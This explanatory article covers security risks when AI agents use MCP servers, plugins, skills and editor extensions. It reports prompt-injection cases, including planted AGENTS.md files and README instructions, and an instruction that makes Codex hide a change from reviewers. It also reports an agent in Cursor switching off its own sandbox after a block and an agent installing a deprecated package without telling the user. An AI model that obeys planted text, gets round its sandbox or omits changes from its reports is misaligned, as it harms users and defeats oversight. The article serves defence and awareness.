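# Trust failures between AI agents and the tools they rely on: MCP servers, plugins and IDE extensions

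## How an AI agent uses outside tools

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. A surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. The components that perform these actions are called tools. Many tools come from people who built neither the model nor the surrounding program, such as the vendor of a bug tracker, a volunteer who shares code online or a colleague.

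Anyone who connects such a tool relies on its author, because the tool may run on the user's computer, supplies text that the model reads, and often holds a password or key for another service. Each of these has led to security failures, which are hard to understand without knowing what passes between the model, the program and the tool.

### The loop

The host is the program around the model, such as a chat app, a coding tool or a code editor, and it carries out every action. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model chooses when to call them but "never runs anything on its own". When the model needs a tool, it outputs a small structured block containing the tool's name and arguments, which other software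 then reads and acts on.

The cycle goes like this:

1. The host sends the model the user's request, together with a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with an ordinary answer or with one or more tool calls.
3. If there are calls, the host executes them and collects the output.
4. The host sends the model a new request that contains the original messages, the model's own calls and the output.
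5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model stops asking for tools.

Step 4 matters most for security. The model retains nothing between requests, so each request must include the whole transcript so far plus any new material. That transcript is the model's context, and it contains all the information the model has about the task. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same flow for that company's models.

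In a common variation, Anthropic runs the code for some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The model still only generates the requests, and Anthropic's servers execute them, sometimes looping through several searches before the developer's program receives anything.

### The Model Context Protocol

A host needs a way to learn which tools exist and how to reach them. Each pairing of an AI application with a data source used to need its own custom code. To solve this problem, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open standard on 25 November 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which has since donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation.

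Adoption of MCP has been fast. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the protocol's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build on it, at more than 400 million in July 2026, four times the level at the start of the year. The release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, published the same day, gave a figure closer to half a billion. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so neither figure is a good measure of how many people use MCP.

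The standard has three roles: host, client and server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* illustrates them with the code editor Visual Studio Code, which is the host. When a user connects the editor to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, the editor creates a client, a component that maintains only that connection. If the user then adds a second server that gives access to local files, the editor creates a second client. The program at the other end of each connection is called an MCP server wherever it runs, even if it is a short script on the user's laptop.

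Servers can offer ready-made prompts and reference data as well as tools. Clients use tools almost entirely through two requests. `tools/list` returns the tools a server offers, and `tools/call` runs one of them.

### One request, message by message

Suppose a programmer uses a coding tool connected to an MCP server for the team's bug tracker, and types "summarise my open bug reports".

The client will normally have sent `tools/list` already. The server's reply contains a definition for each tool. In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down, a definition for this (invented) tracker might look like this:

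```json
{
  "name": "list_bug_reports",
  "description": "List bug reports in the team's tracker. Use this when the user asks about bugs or their status.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "assignee": { "type": "string", "description": "A user name" },
      "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["open", "closed"] }
    }
  }
}
```

The input schema exists partly so that software can check arguments against it. The description is ordinary prose, read mainly by the model.

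Next the host gathers the tool definitions from all connected servers into one list and sends it to the model with the programmer's sentence. (When there are a great many tools, some hosts load a definition only when the model searches for it.) The model answers with a call to `list_bug_reports`, filling in the programmer's user name and the status "open".

The host now works out which server the tool belongs to. It may also pause and ask the programmer for permission, since the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a call. Then the client sends the second kind of request, shown here without its housekeeping fields:

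```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_bug_reports",
    "arguments": { "assignee": "dana", "status": "open" }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the reports and returns a tool result:

```json
{
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "#212 Export button does nothing in Firefox. #219 Dates appear in the wrong time zone."
    }
  ],
  "isError": false
}
```

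The host adds this text to the context and calls the model a second time. The model has nothing left to look up, so it writes a two-sentence summary for the programmer. Producing that summary took four messages between client and server and two calls to the model.

In older tutorials, this exchange begins with an "initialize" handshake. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the revision of 28 July 2026 removed that handshake, and each request now carries its own version information. The revision also tightened the authorization rules.

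In this example the server received only a tool name, a user name and a status. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that servers should be unable to read the whole conversation or look into one another, and it makes the host responsible for enforcing this. This principle does not keep a server's own text out of the conversation, and here both the server's description and its result became part of it.

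### Local and remote servers

MCP messages mean the same thing however they travel, and there are two standard ways for them to travel.

A local server uses standard input and output, or stdio, the text streams that an operating system gives every program. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine, writes requests to the server's input, one per line, and reads replies from its output. Willison's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) describes the first working version of MCP, in which users configured the Claude desktop app to run extra processes of this kind.

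A remote server is already running on another computer, typically one belonging to the company whose service it connects to. In Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the client sends each message as a separate web request to a single address, and one server can handle many clients. Sentry's server works this way.

Connecting a local server means running someone else's program on the user's own computer, while connecting a remote server means sending data to someone else's computer. "Local" refers only to where the program runs. A local server for a cloud-based bug tracker still has to contact the cloud, and the protocol doesn't prevent it from contacting other places too.

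### Plugins, skills and editor extensions

An integration is any outside component that a user connects to an agent, and an MCP server is one kind. Vendors use the other names loosely, so a "plugin" in one product may be an "extension" in another. It therefore helps to ask whether a component adds running code, text for the model, credentials, or some mixture of these.

A skill is a folder of written instructions for a type of task, such as formatting a company's release notes. The host loads the instructions when the task comes up. The folder may also contain scripts for the agent to run. An extension for a code editor, or IDE (integrated development environment), is a program that runs as part of the editor and may have nothing to do with AI. It affects the model only if it offers tools or adds material to the context. In several current coding agents, a plugin is a package that can bundle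 skills, MCP servers and other pieces into one installation.

| Integration | Running code | Text for the model | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local MCP server | A program on the user's machine | Tool descriptions and results | Often a key for an outside service |
| Remote MCP server | Only on the operator's machines | Tool descriptions and results | Often a token for the user's account |
| Skill | None, or scripts that the agent can run | Instructions for a type of task | Rarely any of its own |
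| IDE extension | A program in the editor | Only if it supplies tools or context | Sometimes a stored sign-in |
| Plugin | Depends on the contents | Depends on the contents | Depends on the contents |

The table describes typical cases, and individual products can differ. The differences it shows between kinds of integration explain why a check designed for one can miss problems in another. For example, a virus scanner that inspects programs can detect little in a skill that consists of three paragraphs of English.

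### One channel for everything

Text from a tool can do harm because it reaches the model in the same context as the developer's instructions and the user's request. In the bug-report example, that context held at least four pieces of text by different people. The coding tool's developer wrote general instructions for the model, the MCP server's developer wrote the tool description, and the programmer typed the request. The titles of the bug reports came from whoever filed them, which on a public tracker could be anyone.

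Anthropic's *Define tools* says that when a developer supplies tools, the company's software combines the tool definitions and the developer's instructions into a single system prompt, the block of standing instructions at the start of the context. The tool definitions come first. OpenAI also injects function definitions into the system message, according to its documentation. Tool results arrive later in the transcript, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to return them in a message with the role "user", the same role used for what the human types.

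In 2025, the *MCP* post on the security blog Embrace The Red confirmed from the outside that tool definitions enter the model's prompt. It got Claude to print part of its system prompt in the Claude desktop app, and the output included the names, descriptions and parameters of tools from a connected server. The post describes the same pattern in an integration older than MCP, in which ChatGPT read a description of a web service in the OpenAPI format.

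A model can partly tell tool results from other text in its context. Each result sits inside a labeled block, and developers train models to give more weight to some parts of the context than to others. But the model receives the label and the text inside the block as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and nothing in the way it processes them forces it to treat any part of that sequence only as information rather than as instructions.

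Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text from a source other than the user or operator as an instruction. For example, a stranger could write in a bug report that any AI assistant reading it should close all the other reports, and an agent might then do so. The server passes on the report accurately and the host runs the call the model generated, so the attack works without a break-in. A hostile sentence in a tool's description can have the same effect.

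Some writers use the term more broadly. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) includes a customer who talked a car dealership's chatbot into a one-dollar sale. In that case the user was the attacker. With outside tools the user is more often the victim, and specialists call this variant "indirect" prompt injection. Schneier's point that many classic security flaws come from systems that mix data with commands applies to both.

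The best known of those flaws, SQL injection, can be reliably prevented. An attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that it can never run the data as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 against expecting an equally reliable fix for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued that a model has no such separation between commands and data, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training and labelling can make an attack less likely to work, but he thinks there is a good chance that they will never rule it out.

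Tool descriptions pose a further difficulty because the model is supposed to act on them. Anthropic advises developers to explain in detail when a tool should and should not be used, and calls this by far the most important factor in how well tools perform. A model that ignored every instruction in a description would be safer, but it would use tools poorly.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a component is trusted if people rely on it, so that its failure can break the security of the whole system. Calling it trusted is therefore closer to a warning than to the compliment it would be in everyday speech. The component is trustworthy if there is evidence that it deserves that reliance, such as a known publisher, source code that competent people have examined, or a record of handling past flaws well.

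A server can be trusted without being trustworthy. Suppose the programmer in the example had found the bug-tracker server on a code-sharing site and connected it after reading only its name. The server is then trusted, because its descriptions are in the model's context and, if it is local, its code is running on the programmer's machine. Connecting it did not establish whether it is trustworthy. Conversely, a server that experts have audited line by line may be trustworthy, but people who have not installed it do not trust it in this sense.

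Documentation often blurs the distinction between "trusted" and "trustworthy". A tool definition can carry annotations, which are short statements about how the tool behaves. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat these as untrusted "unless they come from trusted servers", but the rule includes no test for which servers are trusted. If "trusted" only means that the user has connected the server, every connected server qualifies and the rule has no effect. Otherwise it must mean "trustworthy", and someone has to examine the evidence that the server is.

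## What must be trusted once a tool is connected

Users can only examine the evidence about components they know they rely on, so they first need a list of those components. In computer security, this list is called the trusted computing base (TCB). Once an agent has outside tools, its TCB includes many people who are not named in the settings.

### The trusted computing base

The standard definition of a trusted computing base (TCB) comes from the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, the US government's 1983 rules for rating computer security, known as the Orange Book. It defines the TCB as the combination of hardware, software and firmware responsible for enforcing a system's security policy. A security policy states what must never happen, such as someone cleared only for secret documents reading a top-secret one.

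Designers in that tradition wanted a simple base, ideally one in which a single component, the reference monitor, made every access decision. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and small enough to test completely. The policy would then hold even if everything outside the base was buggy or hostile.

For agents, the trusted computing base (TCB) is better defined by the test for a trusted component, which is whether its failure can break security. The TCB is then everything whose failure or malice can break the security policy, even if nobody designed it with security in mind. The Orange Book's definition, read literally, covers only the parts meant to enforce the policy, which would exclude a weather tool.

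Membership in the base therefore depends on the policy. In the bug-report example, suppose the policy has two rules. Nobody outside the team may read the source code, and the agent may not change or send anything unless the programmer's request calls for it. Before the programmer connects any tools, the base for these rules already contains the laptop, its operating system, the host, the model and the company that runs the model on its servers.

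### Joining by code and joining by text

Some integrations must be trusted because their code runs on the user's machine. A local MCP server or editor extension can open files or network connections without any tool call, so even a model that recognised every attempt to deceive it would offer no protection. What the program can reach depends on the permissions it runs with. At the security company Corelight, the MCP servers on one administrator's workstation contacted 11 management systems, including the firewall, over 1,600 times in one week, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026). Any code that got into those servers would have had the same access.

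An integration must also be trusted if its text can steer the model, even if it runs no program on the user's machine. The tool that does the damage often comes from someone else. Steering the model is less reliable than running code because it works only when the model follows the text, but it can still work often. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports that when researchers hid instructions in README files, the setup guides that accompany shared code, agents sent sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases. That was the highest rate, so the typical rate was presumably lower.

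The two routes can also combine. NVIDIA described an attack that starts with a compromised library, ready-made code that a project depends on. When the library detects that it is running under Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it writes an AGENTS.md file into the project. Developers use these files to give coding agents standing instructions. This one instructs Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program it is working on and to omit the change from its summaries for human reviewers.

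OpenAI replied that the attack adds little to the risk that a compromised library already poses. That is correct about who must be trusted, because the library's authors had to be trusted as soon as their code ran. The library could have altered the program by itself, but the instruction file adds concealment, because the agent makes the change and then gives the reviewer a summary that omits it.

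### Publishers, update channels and strangers

Adding one line to a settings file can mean trusting many people, most obviously the server's publisher. Whoever controls the account that releases a server can replace its code or its descriptions, and so can an attacker who takes over that account.

The update channel must also be trusted. Hosts often start a local server with a package runner, a program that downloads the server from a public registry and launches it in one step. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Most servers need other packages, called dependencies, which the runner also downloads.

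James Lagermann, a director at Corelight, checked a server that the company had set to one fixed release. Help Net Security reports that it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software development kit. In one server that Corelight examined, this happened because the runner ignored the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and fingerprint of every dependency. The runner instead chose versions from the registry each time it rebuilt the installation.

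Lagermann found drift, but the article mentions no infection. Frequent rebuilding increases the risk because each rebuild is another chance to download a hijacked release, which may be available for only minutes or hours before someone removes it. In June 2026, a variant of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages, hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI.

Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from its own lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would pull dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at each install or image build. The sample wasn't random, but it included servers that vendors recommend. The company then froze five servers by installing each once from its lock file and launching it directly. Over two weeks and 457 starts, their packages never changed. Freezing removes the need to trust the registry's future releases,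 but it also leaves existing flaws in place. In one frozen server, 40 packages were older than the versions the runner would have downloaded that day, and some of those were security-sensitive.

The last group is the hardest to list because it includes anyone who can write content that a tool returns. They don't need an account with the publisher or access to the registry, and in the case of the bug tracker, they only need to file a bug.

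### An example with five servers

Suppose the programmer now has five servers connected in one session.

| Server | Publisher or operator | Code on the laptop | Others who can put text into its results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug tracker (remote) | The tracker company | None | Anyone who can file a report |
| Project files (local) | A volunteer | The server and its dependencies | The author of any file in the folder, including downloaded libraries |
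| Email (remote) | The email company | None | Anyone who knows the address |
| Web pages (local) | A software firm | The server and its dependencies | The owner of any page the agent opens, and people who comment there |
| Weather (remote, no sign-in) | A hobbyist | None | The agency that supplies the forecasts |

The programmer made five choices, which require trusting, among others, five publishers or operators, the registries that deliver the two local servers, and whoever wrote the software those two servers depend on. If each local server needed as many packages as Corelight's, the two would need up to 138 in total, or fewer if they shared some. The programmer must also trust the people in the last column, whom nobody can count. Before connecting any tools, the programmer already had to trust the operating system, the host, the model and its provider.

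The servers can also affect one another. Text that arrives through any of the five could direct the model to use the tools of any of the other four, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs. The order matters because an email that gets the model to read a source file is a different failure from a source file that gets the model to send an email. An attacker who wants to steal code might use both. In general, *n* servers give *n*(*n* − 1) pairs, so adding a sixth server would add ten pairs, and ten servers would give 90.

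All of this can happen without one server contacting another, because the model carries the influence between them. MCP's design principle that servers should not be able to see into one another can therefore hold without preventing it. Some attacks, known as tool shadowing, go further and use one server's description to change how the model uses another server's tool.

Each pair is a possible route, though most would be of little use to an attacker. The most worrying routes end at the email or file server. A route that ends at the weather server could also leak data, because the model could put a line of source code in the field meant for a place name, and the hobbyist's machine would receive it.

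The 20 pairs leave out five cases in which text that came through a server directs that same server's tools. The security firm Pluto Security describes one involving the official MCP connector of Apify, a web-scraping service. A web page that the connector had scraped triggered a second Apify action, which nobody had asked for and which ran under the user's sign-in.

The count is also right only if all five servers share one context. If the programmer used three in one session and two in another, and nothing passed between the sessions, there would be only 6 + 2 = 8 pairs.

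### Cases that look like exceptions

The weather server is in the base for the programmer's second rule, even though it only reads data. A read-only tool can't change the data behind it, but this doesn't limit what the model does after reading the tool's answer. If a forecast came with a sentence asking the agent to forward the latest emails, the agent could do so through the email server. In a chat app with no other tools, the same sentence could at worst lead to a bad answer. A coding tool usually has built-in tools for editing files and running commands, so a weather server would be in the base there even if it were the only integration.

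A remote server that holds no credentials runs nothing on the laptop and has no key to steal. Online documentation is in much the same position, yet it has already led agents to run strangers' code with the agents' own permissions. Researchers at Pandex examined 8,565 llms.txt files, which companies publish to tell AI agents how to use their products. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that they found 237 references to packages that were missing, misspelled or out of date. Anyone could register some of the names. The researchers published their own packages, which only reported back, and received the first report within four minutes. In their test, a one-line request to build a project from a vendor's documentation was enough, even without mentioning llms.txt. In one case, someone had already used the same method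 to deliver real malware.

A sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can touch, comes closer to an exception. If it works, a local server's code can no longer read the source files, and reliance shifts from the server to the sandbox. But this closes only one of the server's two ways into the base, because its descriptions and results must still leave the sandbox to be useful, and they go straight to the model. To close the other, the host would have to restrict the text too, for instance by accepting only a number between −90 and 60 from the weather server and by writing the tool's description itself. A number in that range can't carry an instruction, but it can still be false, so a policy about accurate forecasts would still depend on the server.

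The model falls within the definition of the trusted computing base because the host executes the calls it generates. Yet it fails every requirement for a reference monitor, because outside text can steer it, code in a local server can act without it, and nobody can test it on more than a small fraction of its possible inputs. The National Cyber Security Centre doubts that training will ever rule out prompt injection, which is a good reason to want the model out of the base, but leaving it off the list would not end the reliance on it. A limit enforced outside the model can remove that reliance for a particular rule. For example, an agent with no way to send anything cannot leak an email, whatever the model outputs.

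Until such limits exist, the chance that an agent runs a planted package depends partly on the model. Tom's Hardware reports that in Pandex's test, GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the package at least 90% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort ran it 30% of the time. The rate was far higher among the most advanced models, which generally act more independently. Even a 30% failure rate is too high for a component that security depends on.

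A list of what must be trusted is useful even when it includes everyone who knows an email address, because the programmer can use it to see what each change would achieve. Disconnecting the email server would remove every stranger who has the address from the trusted base, while auditing the email company's code would remove none of them. The list is still too long to check, which designers in the Orange Book tradition would have treated as a fault in the system.

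### Members that nobody chose

In the cases so far, the programmer has connected every server on purpose. Agents can also install servers, and then the user may not know which one the agent installed.

When a developer asks a coding agent to connect to GitHub, the agent has to pick a package. Researchers at Glow Labs read transcripts of real coding sessions and found agents installing or suggesting MCP servers that their maintainers had abandoned, a pattern they named MCPhantom. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package name from the model's training data, according to Help Net Security's November 2026 article on the study, *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name.

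The 98% figure supports only the claim that when a deprecated server turned up in a session, the user had rarely asked for it. It doesn't measure how often agents choose deprecated servers, because Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which one had turned up. The article doesn't give the number of sessions, and the role of training data is the researchers' inference.

GitHub maintains its own MCP server, but in one session the agent chose an old reference server from Anthropic instead. The maintainers of that server's repository archived it in May 2025 and no longer issue security updates. The researchers saw the same pattern in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and two other Claude products, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Having the agent check first does not always prevent this. In another session, the agent looked the package up on npm, received a deprecation notice, installed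 it anyway and never told the user.

Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in these reference servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent operate a web browser. A prompt injection can make the agent start another program instead of the browser, which lets the attacker run any command. The host allows this because the user has approved web browsing. With this server connected, anyone whose text reaches the model may be able to run code on the machine. Nobody has yet seen an attacker exploit the flaw, but the maintainers closed Glow Labs' report as out of scope, so no fix will come from that repository.

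Since July 2025, npm has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of the abandoned packages that Glow Labs counted, and five of them are among its top 100 MCP packages. Automated systems probably account for many of those downloads, so the total doesn't show how many people use the packages. One package, the old GitHub server, has six owners and had 185,239 downloads in a single week. Its owners can't withdraw it, because npm allows that only when a package has one owner, under 300 weekly downloads and no other public package that depends on it. Security teams may also miss it, because a server that a package runner launches doesn't appear in any project's dependency file.

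An attack can begin when a user simply opens a folder, whereas in MCPhantom the user had at least asked for a server of some kind. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file, hidden in what looked like a coding challenge, that a code editor would read as soon as someone opened the project. Security software failed to detect the file for several days. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, an article in Finnish, reports that Check Point Research found that a project file could make Claude Code start a malicious MCP server without warning the user. That vulnerability has since been fixed.

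A case from October 2026 didn't even require a project. Gal Weizman and Omer Samet of the security company Forever Security found an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer, and published their analysis on 22 October as Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, it told Codex to install a malicious npm package. The attack runs as follows:

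1. A web page saves the file to the Downloads folder. Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow this by default and only show a notification, while Brave asks first.
2. The user starts Codex in that folder and gives it any task. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in folders it has marked as trusted, and Downloads becomes one once the user has worked there.
3. Following the file, Codex adds a new MCP server to its settings for the whole computer.
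4. Every later Codex session, in any folder, starts that "server", and the attacker's command runs.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts in the company's tests. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine.

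For Claude Code, the researchers had to write a different file, which asked the agent to send its traffic through a supposed company gateway. This exposed the user's login token to a server the researchers controlled. Help Net Security reports that Claude complied about half the time. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (VPNLab editorial team, 2026) reports instead that the attack went on to run code in half of the tests, so it is unclear which step the figure measures.

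Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Marc David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever Security blocked the installation on the customer's machine before any code ran, and could not determine how the file got there. The company demonstrated the route through a web page, but nobody knows whether the attacker used it. About half of the company's customers run a coding agent in Downloads, according to its own data, but companies that pay to have their agents monitored may use them more than most.

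Even if agents must read the instruction files in their folders, a host can require the user's consent before adding a server to every future session, and Check Point's case shows that a vendor can stop a server from starting without warning. Weizman and Samet therefore go too far when they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that obeys such a file is working as designed. For now, as VPNLab notes, the agent's changes to the settings remain after the planted file is deleted, until someone removes them by hand.

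## The rights an integration inherits

The damage an integration can do depends on its rights, which users rarely choose. To connect a server to a coding tool, a programmer typically enters a command or web address in a settings file, which may have no setting for what the server can access. The server gets its rights from other sources, such as the account it runs under or a token it holds.

### Permission and authority

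A program uses ambient authority when it can access a resource just by naming it, because the account it runs under has permission. If a program asks to open `notes.txt`, the operating system checks whether the program's account has the right to read that file, but not why the program is opening it. On an ordinary laptop, programs run under the account of the person who started them, so each can open nearly everything that person can.

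The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the rights its task requires. Ambient authority makes this hard to achieve, because a person's account needs the rights for everything that person does, from writing code to filing taxes.

A component's authority, meaning everything it can bring about, can therefore be much broader than the permission a user thinks they have granted. Some of that authority is indirect. The security researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding tools, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 30+ Flaws in AI Coding Tools Enabling Data Theft* (2025). In several, a prompt injection got the agent to edit the code editor's settings so that the editor ran a program the attacker chose. The user had allowed the agent to edit files without asking each time. Because some of those files control the editor, the agent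 could also start programs. According to Marzouk, vendors considered the editor's features safe because they had been there for years, and didn't reconsider them when they added an agent.

### Programs that run as the user

When a host starts a local MCP server, the operating system normally runs it under the same account as the host. In Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the protocol's maintainers warn that an attacker who compromises such a server can run any command with the client's privileges. They require hosts that offer one-click installation to show the user the exact command first. But they only recommend starting the server in a sandbox with few rights, so a host can meet every requirement and still give each server everything the user has. (Whether the protocol itself should prevent this is a matter of dispute.)

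A linter is a program that checks source code for likely mistakes. A programmer might connect one as a local server so that the agent can check its own work. The following comparison shows what the linter needs and what it can reach on a typical laptop without a sandbox.

| Resource | What the linter needs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The current project | To read the files, and perhaps correct them | All of it |
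| Other projects | Nothing | Every project the programmer can open |
| SSH keys, which log the programmer in to other computers | Nothing | The key files |
| Cloud credentials | Nothing | The files where cloud tools store them |
| Other passwords and tokens | Nothing | Any that the host passes on or that sit in readable files |
| The network | Nothing, or one address for updates | Most of the internet, and machines inside the company |
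| Editor and agent settings | Its own | Most of the programmer's, including which servers to start |

Some laptops have protections that slightly limit what an integration can reach. A passphrase makes a stolen key file harder to use, and macOS asks the user before an application opens certain folders. However, a server often inherits the permissions the user has already granted to the editor that started it.

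Reading a key does no harm until the key leaves the machine, but the linter can also use the network, so it could send the key out. The linter could work with far less access. If the agent sent it the text of one file and received a list of warnings, it would need no disk access. Many linters also read the project's configuration and other source files, so read access to one folder is a more realistic minimum.

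In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026), a guide for Red Hat, Benjamin Kapner points out that none of a Claude Code plugin's components run in a sandbox and that all of them inherit the user's permissions. A skill can invoke a command that calls a script that contacts an MCP server, even though the user agreed only to install the plugin. Some plugins also include hooks that run commands at the start of every session, before the user has typed anything.

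A local server's rights can include modifying the host. The security company Knostic built an MCP server that modified the browser inside the code editor Cursor. Once the user enabled the server and restarted Cursor, Knostic's code ran in every tab opened in that browser. MCP relies on the host to isolate servers from one another, which is a weak safeguard if a server can rewrite parts of the host.

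Editor extensions also inherit the user's rights. Visual Studio Code runs them in a separate process, the extension host, which keeps a slow extension from freezing the editor. That process still runs as the user, so a faulty extension can be dangerous even if its author is honest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* describes flaws that OX Security found in four extensions with over 128 million downloads between them. One extension displays formatted text, and a malicious document could use it to scan the local network and send data out, neither of which a text viewer needs to do. In February 2026, OX Security said that three of the flaws were still unpatched more than five months after it had reported them.

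### Browsers inside coding tools

A standalone web browser also runs with the user's rights, but it passes almost none of them on to the pages it displays, so it can run code from thousands of strangers without giving them access to the user's files.

Several coding tools now contain a browser, which lets the agent preview a web app or read documentation. Gal Weizman of Forever Security tested five of them and published the results as EMBRACE on 29 October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Weizman checked three rules that standalone browsers follow: a page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read other files, and only the browser writes the address bar. Each vendor had loosened its browser's restrictions to make it more useful to the agent, and each product broke one of the rules.

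In Codex, Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop, a page stored in a project could read files elsewhere on the disk. The test project looked like a financial report. When the developer asked the assistant to set it up, the assistant offered a link to the page, and clicking the link gave the page this access. Claude Desktop and Visual Studio Code restricted such pages to their project folder, but the restriction didn't cover background scripts launched by the page. Codex had no such restriction. On Forever Security's own machine, the page collected SSH keys and developer tokens and sent them out.

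A sandbox does little to limit an agent's rights if the agent can switch it off. In one attack on Cursor, a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer approved it by pressing Enter. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time.

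The flaw in GitHub Copilot let a page show a false address above a fake sign-in form. This might trick a developer into typing a password, but it gave the page no access to the disk, so the flaw had less to do with inherited rights.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so its research is also advertising, but that the company documented the technical details well. The vendors' responses give the findings some further support. Cursor and GitHub fixed their flaws in October. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports because the user had already told the tool to trust the project, but Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Codex and Visual Studio Code had no fix when Forever Security published.

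### Tokens and scopes

A remote server doesn't inherit the rights of the programmer's account on the laptop. If it needs access to the programmer's data, it usually gets a token through OAuth, a standard for granting one service limited access to another.

Suppose a separate company runs the MCP server for the bug tracker. When the programmer connects it, a browser opens the tracker's own sign-in page, which lists the rights the server is requesting. If the programmer agrees, the tracker issues a token, a string of characters that the server presents with each later request. The company never learns the programmer's password, but it can use the token even when the agent isn't running, until the token expires or the programmer withdraws it.

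The rights attached to a token are called scopes. A bug tracker might define `bugs:read` for reading reports and `bugs:write` for changing them. Scopes make least privilege possible, because the tracker can refuse any request that goes beyond them.

Tokens often carry far more rights than the task needs. Model Context Protocol's maintainers explain that this can happen when a server publishes a list of every scope it supports and the client requests them all. A token for looking up a file may then also carry `db:*` and `admin:*`, where the asterisk stands for every operation of that kind. Some developers also bundle unrelated rights into the first request to avoid asking again later. This is convenient for users too, because they see only one consent screen and their tasks don't stop halfway for lack of a right.

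Someone who steals the token, for instance from a log file, can use all of those rights at once, and revoking the token interrupts everything that depends on it. Investigators also learn less from the records, because a single all-purpose scope doesn't show what the user meant to allow.

The maintainers recommend scope minimisation, which means starting with few rights and adding more when a task requires them. For the bug tracker, it would work like this:

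1. The first token carries only `bugs:read`.
2. The programmer asks the agent to close a report. The server rejects the call and names the missing scope, `bugs:write`.
3. The client asks the programmer to approve that scope.
4. If the programmer agrees, the client gets a new token and repeats the call.

In step 2, the server should list only the missing scopes. If it listed every scope, the client might request them all again.

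Starting with few rights limits what a thief can do with a token stolen early on, but rights added later tend to stay. A programmer who has the agent close one report on Monday may leave it able to close any report on Friday. The service also determines how narrow a scope can be. If a tracker has one scope for changing reports, the programmer can't use it to limit the agent to a single report. And anyone who can steer the agent can use whatever rights the token grants without seeing the token.

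### Agents on build servers

A build server tests and publishes software automatically, for example whenever someone changes the code. It often holds secrets that few employees have, such as the keys for publishing a release. Some teams now run agents there to sort incoming bug reports. Nobody is present to approve each tool call, so someone has to set the agent's permissions beforehand, and these are often the vendor's defaults.

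At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated attacks on these defaults. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the flaws were in repositories, or shared code projects, owned by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each attack began with a GitHub issue, a public bug report that anyone with an account can file.

An attendee's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describe three rounds against Anthropic's agent:

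- The agent could run a few version-control commands without approval, after 23 checks for suspicious text. Meged found an innocent-looking option that made one of them start another program, which exposed every secret in the job. Anthropic took away most of the agent's access to commands.
- Meged then found a read-only command that needed no approval and, unlike similar commands, wasn't restricted to the project folder. Anthropic replied that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier. Meged used the command to read the secrets, and a reporting feature published them. Anthropic closed that outlet.
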